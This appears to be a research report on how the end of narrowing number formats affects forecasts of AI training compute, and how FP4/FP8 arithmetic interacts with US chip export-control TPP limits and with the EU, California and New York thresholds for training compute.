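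## Effects on forecasts of total AI compute

Chip performance is only one factor in a forecast of total AI compute. For the world's accelerators together, the compute that buyers add in a year is

compute added = spending on chips × operations per second per dollar

For a single training run, the formula is

training compute = chips × rate per chip × time × utilisation

where utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve. For example, 10,000 Rubin GPUs with an FP8 peak of 17.5 petaFLOP/s, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

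A narrower number format raises operations per second per dollar in the first formula and the rate per chip in the second, but it usually lowers utilisation. In NVIDIA's MLPerf comparison of FP4 with FP8, the peak rate tripled but training ran only 1.9 times as fast, so utilisation fell by more than a third. A forecast that raises the rate but holds utilisation constant will overstate the gain. The developer chooses the spending, time and number of chips, and the number format doesn't directly change them.

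### Measured growth

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the growth in compute for frontier training runs at about 4 times a year. The installed stock grows more slowly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. (Inference also gains from better memory, larger scale-up domains and software.)

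Epoch AI estimated growth in performance per dollar from the sales, prices and peak rates of 24 accelerators. For each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, it divided the combined performance of all chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted growth is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% from bootstrap samples. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell came to dominate sales.

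The prices cover only the accelerator, not the server around it. They include NVIDIA's profit margin but not Google's or Amazon's, because those companies pay only what their manufacturing partners charge. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears 2.5 times as cost-effective as the GB300, which overstates what an outside buyer would gain.

### What bit-operations remove

Epoch measures performance in bit-operations, meaning the peak rate multiplied by the bit width. US export controls call this product total processing performance (TPP), with the rate in teraFLOP/s. An H100 does 990 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,980 in FP8, so its TPP is about 15,800 in either format. Supporting a narrower format doesn't raise either measure if halving the bit width exactly doubles the rate.

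The GB200's headline performance gain over the H100 is fivefold, but the gain is 2.5-fold when measured in bit-operations. The same change of measure reduces the gain in performance per dollar from 3.5-fold to 1.76-fold.

Counting in bit-operations removes only this linear part of a format gain. The GB300's FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate, so its TPP is 60,000 in FP4 and 40,000 in FP8. Epoch's table evidently uses the higher value, because the lower one would imply a price of about $28,000 for the GB300, below the $37,000 implied for the older GB200. The 49% trend therefore still includes a one-time gain from moving chip area to FP4. Repeating Epoch's fit with the GB300 counted at its FP8 rate gives 40% a year, which is a safer figure for a forecast that assumes formats get no narrower.

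### H100-equivalents

Forecasters often express compute as a number of equivalent H100s. That number depends on how they match the chips, as the table shows for one GPU of each kind, using dense rates.

| GPU | Both in BF16 | Both in FP8 | By TPP | Each in its narrowest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 17.7 |

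For the GB200, the first three methods agree, and only the last counts the gain from halving the number of bits. They diverge for Rubin, where a BF16 count leaves out most of the improvement and a count by narrowest format includes the gains from both halving the bits and shifting circuitry to narrow formats. A forecaster who switched from the first method to the last between two reports would find a 4.4-fold increase even if no chips had been added.

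Amazon announced clusters of up to 100,000 Trainium2 chips with a combined peak of 65 exaFLOP/s (65 × 10¹⁸). Epoch AI calculated that this was equivalent to 66,000 H100s if the figure was for FP16, or 33,000 if it was for FP8.

The same ambiguity affects estimates that start from electricity. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's reported power capacity into compute based on the mix of chips NVIDIA sold each year, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU, one megawatt supplies 400 Rubin GPUs. Those count as 1,600 H100-equivalents in BF16, 3,500 in FP8, or 7,100 if each chip is measured in its narrowest format.

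### Keeping up fourfold growth until 2030

Suppose training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the size Epoch considers feasible by then. Four years earlier, the run would have been 256 times smaller, or about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table assumes 100 days of training at 40% utilisation, starting with Rubin in FP8. It holds each GPU at $50,000 and 2.5 kilowatts. (Epoch's figures imply about $42,000 for a GB300.)

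| | 2026 | 2030, rate grows 2.0 times a year | 2030, rate grows 1.36 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per GPU (petaFLOP/s) | 17.5 | 280 | 60 |
| GPUs | 13,000 | 210,000 | 970,000 |
| Cost of GPUs | $0.6 billion | $10 billion | $48 billion |
| Power (megawatts) | 32 | 520 | 2,400 |

With the slower growth, the developer needs 4.7 times as many GPUs, or 760,000 more. This adds $38 billion in cost and 1,900 megawatts of power.

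The number of GPUs is the most reliable of these results, because a GPU that did 280 petaFLOP/s would almost certainly cost more and draw more power than one that did 60. Operations per joule are a better basis for calculating power. If efficiency improves 15% a year, roughly the gain from new manufacturing processes, the run needs 4,700 megawatts regardless of how many GPUs share the work. At 28% a year, it needs 3,100 megawatts. The end of narrowing number formats therefore raises power demand only by removing a way to cut the energy per operation.

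The same is true of cost. If performance per dollar grows between 40% and 49% a year, the GPUs for the 2030 run would cost $34 billion to $43 billion, not including servers, networks and buildings. That is a large sum, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The GPUs would also be used for several years, so their cost could be spread beyond a single run.

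Supply is a harder constraint. The number of GPUs needed grows by a factor of 2.9 a year in the slower case and 2.0 in the faster one, while Epoch expected GPU production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. A developer could make up the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips, as the leading companies have been doing, or by training for longer. Epoch found that training runs have lengthened by 20% a year. Four more years at that rate would double the 100-day training run and halve the number of GPUs needed. Moving from FP8 to FP4, with 15% of the work left in FP8, would reduce that number by a further factor of 1.7 at peak rates. Both remedies are limited, since Epoch doubts that developers will train for more than a year while algorithms keep improving.

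### Forecasts that already use same-format rates

Epoch's forecast for 2030 hardly depends on formats narrower than eight bits. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s in a 16-bit format with 27 megawatts of installed capacity. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, and Epoch divides that by three savings:

- 4 for more efficient hardware, from a trend of 1.28 times a year in peak operations per watt
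- 2 for a single switch from 16 bits to FP8
- 3 for longer training

Epoch's forecast requires a roughly 200-fold increase in power, to 6 gigawatts. Epoch considered four-bit training but "conservatively" assumed that it wouldn't be useful. The forecast therefore wouldn't fall if number formats stopped shrinking at FP4, and successful FP4 training would reduce the power needed. A 1.7-fold gain from FP4 would cut the 6 gigawatts to about 3.5, but the 8% speedup that Thinking Machines Lab measured in pretraining would save less than half a gigawatt.

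Epoch's assumption of a fourfold efficiency gain by 2030 has held up well so far. An H100 needs 1,700 watts including its share of servers and cooling, or about 850 watts per petaFLOP/s in FP8, so a fourfold gain would lower this to about 210. NVIDIA's figures for a site full of Rubin GPUs already work out to 143, or 180 even at the 3.15 kilowatts per GPU in the Kimi K3 test. Much of this early gain came from the one-time shift of circuitry to FP8, but reaching the forecast level doesn't require another such shift.

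*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the hardware projections for AI 2027, a scenario about the rapid development of advanced AI. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chip efficiency contributes a factor of 1.35 a year, taken from Epoch's historical trend, and the number of chips contributes 1.65. The forecast does not assume another halving of the bits per number. Dean measured efficiency per unit of die area, so the extra dies in each package count toward the number of chips.

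Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 15 million or more that Epoch counted. If the stock Epoch counted grew 2.6 times a year, the rate Epoch measured, it would reach at least 39 million by the end of 2026, compared with Dean's projection of 40 million. The comparison is loose because the two sources may not convert chips to H100-equivalents in the same way.

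Whether Dean's projection for Rubin was too high or too low depends on the measure. He expected 6 petaFLOP/s in FP16, or six H100s. Rubin's 16-bit rate is 4 petaFLOP/s, so by that measure his forecast was 50% too high. But he defined H100-equivalents by TPP, and by TPP a Rubin GPU equals 8.9 H100s, so his forecast was a third too low. Either error is about as large as one year of growth in the chip trend he used.

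Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work, so its agreement with him is not independent evidence. The only format gain in the September 2025 forecast of price-performance about fourfold above trend was the switch from FP8 to FP4, which the assumption here allows. The end of gains from narrower formats mainly undermines projections that extend headline gains per GPU, such as Huang's law.

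### Counting the same gain twice

Forecasters often multiply growth in physical compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a developer needs for the same result. A switch to a narrower format can go under either heading. Suppose a developer trains a model in FP8 and then trains an equally good one in FP4 on the same GPUs, with the same number of operations, in half the time:

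| Unit of compute | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bit-operations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Operations for hardware, bit-operations for algorithms | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each of the first two rows is consistent. In the second, the hardware does the same number of bit-operations per second, but the training run needs half as many. The last row mixes the first two, so it shows a fourfold gain when the developer's actual gain was twofold.

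Forecasters can easily mix units because published estimates use different ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates improvements in algorithmic efficiency and finds somewhat faster progress than earlier work. A forecaster who combines such an estimate with a hardware trend has to check that both measure compute the same way.

Forecasts that use prices carry a greater risk of double counting. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That fall already includes cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by 1.49 for better chips would count hardware gains twice, and the error would grow to a factor of 4.9 over four years. Dividing by 1.49 leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year. This remainder includes better algorithms, any change in profit margins, and the linear part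 of format gains, which Epoch's 49% excludes. In a year when developers moved their inference from FP8 to FP4 and doubled its speed, algorithms and margins would account for only a factor of 1.7 to 3.4.

### Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress

Slower growth in chip performance matters less to forecasts of AI capabilities if most progress comes from elsewhere. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

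Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. At Epoch's growth rate of 4.1 times a year, the largest runs would reach about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a sixth of that. The trend could still hold, because it concerns the largest runs and Kaplan's statement is consistent with a few much bigger ones.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes some of Kaplan's evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gains came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning. The example shows that pretraining loss is a poor guide to capability, but because later training also uses compute, it is weaker evidence that algorithmic improvements caused the gains.

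*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that progress may accelerate as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. He still regards compute as an important foundation for that research. If so, slower chips would limit how many experiments a developer can run, and counts of training operations would not capture this effect.

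Anthropic's figure, like all these forecasts, is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a number format. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, pointed this out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in FP8, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the announcement, he considered a quarter as many operations but also switched his guess to BF16, in which each operation takes an H100 twice as long. His hardware estimate therefore fell only by half, to 25,000 H100s. The format would matter even more on Rubin. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations in 100 days take about 7,200 GPUs in BF16 and 1,650 in FP8.

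## Effects on legal thresholds for chips and training runs

US export controls restrict chips above a set performance level, while laws in the European Union, California and New York apply to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. The chip rules multiply each operation by its bit width, so halving the bit width and doubling the speed leaves a chip's rating unchanged. The training laws count operations without adjusting for bit width, so a cluster reaches their thresholds sooner when it computes faster in a narrower format.

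### How US rules rate a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, rates chips by their total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the teraFLOP/s figure on a datasheet. The bit length is that of the wider input to the multiplication, so multiplying a four-bit weight by an eight-bit activation counts as eight bits. Exporters use dense rates and add them up across all the processing units on the chip. If the chip's formats give different values, exporters use the highest.

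An earlier measure, from October 2022, multiplied bits by "TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. A commenter objected that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the measure with TPP.

The main line is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 teraFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, 600 trillion operations per second in an eight-bit one, or 1,200 in a four-bit one. Weaker chips can still need a licence because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. (The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, the kind that all leading processes now use.)

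| TPP | Performance density | Control category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a, the stricter one |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The density test covers small, fast chips that a buyer could combine into a large system. A chip limited to a TPP of 4,700, with a die of 400 square millimetres, has a density of 11.8, which puts it in the stricter category. To escape both categories, the maker would have to spread the same performance over more than 2,900 square millimetres, or 3.4 dies at the reticle limit.

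As chips improve, it takes less silicon to reach a fixed TPP threshold. Assuming each compute die is as large as the reticle limit allows, the H100 has a TPP of about 18 per square millimetre and Rubin about 82. At Rubin's density, about 20 square millimetres of silicon reaches a TPP of 1,600, and about 59 reaches 4,800. The rules exempt chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. Some of these chips above that threshold can still use licence exceptions.

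### How number formats affect TPP

The table multiplies each GPU's dense rate by the bit width of the format.

| GPU | TPP in BF16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – | 15,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

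The rating multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its number format, so doubling the speed by halving the bits leaves the rating unchanged. Only the gains beyond that doubling, which the GB300 and Rubin achieve in narrow formats, raise it.

From the H100 to Rubin, TPP rose 8.8-fold, half as much as operations per second in each chip's narrowest format. If formats stay at four bits, the two will grow at the same pace. That pace will probably be slower than the 72% a year that TPP averaged over that period, because part of that growth came from shifting circuitry to narrow formats, which can't continue for long.

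A two-bit format would probably leave the rating unchanged. If two-bit arithmetic were 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as FP4, as estimated earlier, the chip's TPP would be lower in two-bit than in FP4, and the higher value would still count. The chip could then do up to 1.8 times as many operations per second without changing its legal status. Under a fixed limit of 21,000, a chip can do at most 1.3 petaFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, 2.6 in an eight-bit one and 5.2 in a four-bit one. If formats stop narrowing at FP4, the maximum under that limit will stay at 5.2 petaFLOP/s.

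TPP counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of a BF16 operation. That weight looks too low for training, because NVIDIA's FP4 run produced results close to those of its FP8 run, although developers achieve a smaller share of the peak rate in FP4. TPP is therefore a reasonable compromise for comparing chips, but it understates the advantage of a chip whose owner can train mostly in FP4.

### The limits in force in December 2026

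In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China or Macau of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The presumption of denial still applies to faster chips. NVIDIA's H200 is under both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,800) and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200 exceeds both.

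The exporter must also meet conditions that don't depend on the chip's speed. A US laboratory must test each shipment, and the total TPP shipped to China and Macau can't exceed half the total that US customers have received of the same product. BIS also describes the policy as covering chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, which would exclude a new chip designed to fit just under the limits.

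The US tariff on advanced chips uses the same measures. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% tariff on products with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 that also fall within set limits on memory bandwidth. The H200's TPP is in that range.

A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have parent companies, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It exempts recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several linked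 ones.

This closed a large gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 BIS had not applied export controls to cloud computing services. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they couldn't import.

The new limit corresponds to about 760 H100s, 300 GB200s or 86 Rubin GPUs. One Rubin NVL72 rack has a TPP of 10.1 million, so it takes two racks to exceed the limit. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes new values for the 4,800 and 21,000 thresholds.

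### The gap between a fixed limit and the newest chip

The GB300's TPP was 2.9 times the 21,000 limit when BIS set it, and Rubin's is 6.7 times the limit. The table projects this ratio forward using two of the growth rates from the earlier projections and the growth rate from the H100 to Rubin. The last column shows how many 2032 GPUs would together exceed the data-centre limit.

| TPP growth factor a year | Newest chip ÷ limit, 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | GPUs to exceed 12,000,000 in 2032 |
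|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| 1.36 | 12 | 23 | 42 | 14 |
| 1.72 | 20 | 58 | 170 | 4 |

The gap doubles every 2.3 years at a growth rate of 1.36 times a year, compared with every 1.3 years at 1.72. With slower growth, BIS would have to revise a limit less often to keep it at a steady distance from the newest chips. Slower growth also gives chipmakers outside US control more time to match the restricted chips, which would weaken the controls, an effect the table doesn't capture.

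Compared with an H200, Rubin has 8.8 times the TPP but only 4 times the BF16 rate and memory bandwidth. The practical gap is therefore smaller than the TPP gap for a buyer who trains in BF16 or generates text for a few users at a time. An H200 can also store weights in four bits, even though it can't multiply them in that format, so it gets most of the memory saving.

### What limits on single chips leave out

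Packaging several dies together makes it less clear what counts as one chip. BIS adds up the TPP of all processing units on an "integrated circuit", and its density formula includes the area of all logic dies, which implies that a package with several dies is a single circuit. But its January definition of interconnect bandwidth mentions "other ICs on the same package", which implies that one package can hold several circuits. Two joined dies with a TPP of 15,000 each would exceed the 21,000 limit on the first reading, because their total is 30,000, but not on the second, which counts each die separately. Rubin would exceed the limit on either reading.

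The memory bandwidth limit covers only DRAM, including HBM. A Groq 3 LPU reads its weights from on-chip SRAM, so that bandwidth doesn't count. Its rack's peak rate implies a TPP of about 9,800 per LPU, so it would need a licence, but it could meet both numerical tests for case-by-case review if any DRAM attached to it were slow enough. The condition about chips already on sale in January, which concerns date rather than performance, would probably still exclude it.

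Links between chips don't affect TPP either. Applicants under the January rule must report a chip's interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the DRAM in its package, but BIS set no limit on either. A maker could join 72 chips with a TPP of 20,000 each into one scale-up domain with a combined TPP of 1.44 million, about as much as ten Rubin GPUs. As growth moves from dies to racks, regulators can infer less from a per-chip limit about the system a buyer can build.

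Quantity is the largest omission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites researchers' estimate that the January policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. A million H200s equal 113,000 Rubin GPUs by TPP and nearly 250,000 by BF16 performance. The 50% cap limits H200 purchases but rises with US sales.

### Changing the chip limits

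The simplest remedy is to revise the thresholds regularly. BIS told commenters in 2023 that its performance parameters might need re-evaluation over time. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said of the January rule that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But revisions depend on the politics of the moment. Officials can cite changing technology to justify a higher limit, to keep US firms selling, or a lower one, because buyers can do more with each operation.

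BIS could avoid repeated decisions by indexing the limit to, say, a sixth of the TPP of the best chip on sale. The limit would be about 23,000 today, and by 2032 it would be about 57,000 if TPP grew by a factor of 1.16 a year or 150,000 if it grew by a factor of 1.36. At the faster rate, buyers in China could get chips as powerful as today's Rubin in the early 2030s, whatever the chips could be used for. Indexing therefore suits a policy of preserving a relative lead, but not one of keeping a particular military capability out of reach.

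Another remedy is to replace the measure. The US government did this in 2006, after agencies concluded that its formula for computer performance couldn't keep up with changes in computer architecture. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula gave similar ratings to cheap, widely available machines and specialised ones with more military significance. Its replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it leaves out most of what an AI accelerator does. A new measure that combined arithmetic, memory and links could become outdated in the same way, and exporters already found the simpler 2022 formula hard to apply.

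Limits on whole clusters avoid many of these problems if they account for number formats. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the reporting rule in US Executive Order 14110 (2023, no longer in force), which covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. If operations are not weighted by bit length, 25,000 Rubin GPUs reach that computing threshold in BF16, but 2,860 are enough in FP4. The November limit avoids this ambiguity because it is set in aggregate TPP.

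Several proposed international agreements would have the same problem as the executive order. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One would regulate clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second, equivalent to 25 Rubin GPUs in BF16 or 3 in FP4. Another would regulate clusters of more than 16 H100s. Measured by TPP, two Rubin GPUs already exceed this threshold, and a single GPU would exceed it around 2028 if TPP grew by a factor of 1.36 a year.

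A cluster limit is harder to enforce than a chip limit, because an exporter can measure a chip before shipping it but has to find out how a data centre will use it. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the January controls to depend mainly on credible audits once the chips are in China, where US influence is limited. Data-centre operators could also try to stay below the November limit by splitting work between sites. BIS tried to prevent this by counting linked data centres together, but Morrison Foerster still regards how sites are added up as a key issue for companies to comment on.

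### Thresholds in training operations

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer can contest this presumption. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the relevant article, which refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training and gives no bit width for the operations. According to a recital, the total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

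California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set the same threshold but also required a computing cost above $100 million. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

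None of these definitions weights an operation by its bit width, so on a literal reading an FP4 operation counts as much as an FP32 one. California's definition includes integer operations, but the EU article mentions only floating-point operations. A developer who trained in four-bit integers could therefore argue that much of the work didn't count in the EU. That argument doesn't apply to current FP4 training, because NVFP4 and MXFP4 are floating-point formats.

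For a given model and amount of data, the number format hardly changes the operation count. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations in any format. A narrower format can raise the count slightly if the developer needs more steps to reach the same loss. With the 5% increase that AMD measured for its best MXFP4 method, a run that takes 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16 would take 1.02 × 10²⁶ and exceed California's threshold.

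The number format changes how soon a cluster reaches the threshold. The table assumes 10,000 Rubin GPUs at 40% of their dense peak rate. The cost covers only the GPUs, at $50,000 each, spread over four years of continuous use.

| Format | Days to 10²⁵ | Days to 10²⁶ | GPU cost of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7.2 | 72 | $25 million |
| FP8 | 1.7 | 17 | $6 million |
| FP4 | 0.8 | 8 | $3 million |

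The FP4 row is optimistic. If 15% of the work stayed in FP8, the cluster would need about 10 days to reach 10²⁶. Even in BF16, the GPU cost is far below the $100 million in the original RAISE Act, so a training run on new hardware would reach the operation threshold well before it reached that cost.

The table also shows that running time and utilisation may not be enough to enforce a threshold. An inspector who knew only that the cluster had run for 10 days at 40% utilisation would calculate 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations for BF16, which is below California's threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁶ for FP4, which is above it. The inspector would need to know the format or see the model's size and training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU Act nor the US executive order sets up an independent technical way to check reported compute.

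### What slower hardware growth does to crossing dates

Slower chips delay some developers more than others. The table gives the number of years until a developer whose largest run in 2026 uses 10²⁵ operations reaches 10²⁶, assuming that only the number of GPUs and the rate per GPU change.

| Growth factor in rate per GPU | Same number of GPUs | Twice as many GPUs each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
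| 1.36 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.16 | 15.5 | 2.7 |

If GPU performance grew by a factor of 1.36 a year instead of 2.03, a university or small company with a fixed number of GPUs would cross the threshold four years later, while a company that doubles its GPUs every year would cross it about eight months later. The end of gains from narrower number formats would therefore help keep small developers below thresholds meant for large ones, but would do little to slow the largest developers.

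The cost of crossing the threshold would also fall more slowly. With the price per GPU fixed, the cost of 10²⁶ operations in FP8 would drop from $6 million to about $1.7 million by 2030 if GPU performance grew by a factor of 1.36 a year, compared with about $0.3 million at a factor of 2.03, which assumes still narrower formats. In both cases, many companies that lawmakers didn't have in mind when they chose the threshold could soon afford 10²⁶ operations.

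### Keeping, indexing or replacing the thresholds

The case for keeping compute thresholds is that compute is measurable, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds on these grounds as an indirect measure of risk, and argues that evaluations of finished models can't cover every risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable. This case gets a little stronger if number formats stop narrowing, because fixed thresholds would go out of date more slowly.

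The main objection is that operations are an unreliable measure of capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and model designs raise capability without more compute, and that methods of counting operations are unclear. The objection has grown stronger in 2026 because most of that year's Claude models fall below California's threshold if Anthropic counts operations as the state does. No plausible change in number formats would have as large an effect on which models the law covers.

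Another gap is inference, the use of a model after training. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the regimes it compares attaches duties to inference, even though a developer can make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. Slower growth in training hardware wouldn't narrow this gap.

One option for lawmakers is to raise the thresholds as the largest training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a stable median of 14 to 16 models over the coming years, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number of regulated companies would stay manageable, and the rule would adjust to any rate of hardware growth. But a model could fall below the threshold because someone else trained a larger one, without becoming any safer, and developers can't be sure of their status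 if rivals keep their training compute secret.

The other option is to lower the threshold so that it tracks a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years to keep covering equally capable models. Hardware growth does not directly affect that calculation, but it determines how many developers can afford training runs above the lower threshold. The threshold would cover more and more developers, including many whose models were by then far behind the frontier.

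The choice of threshold depends on whether the law is meant to cover the few most advanced models or every model above a certain level of danger. The EU can pursue either aim because the European Commission can raise or lower its threshold by delegated act, without full parliamentary approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends regular expert reviews for the same purpose.

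A third proposal is to count bit-operations, as TPP does for chips. A limit of 10²⁶ operations in a 16-bit format would become 1.6 × 10²⁷ bit-operations, and a developer training in FP4 could then do 4 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching it. This would keep the threshold closer to a fixed amount of hardware, but it would also let a developer avoid regulation by switching formats, with little effect on what the model can do. For a law concerned with what a model can do, plain operations are the better unit, and the developer should report the number format so that regulators can check the total against the hardware.
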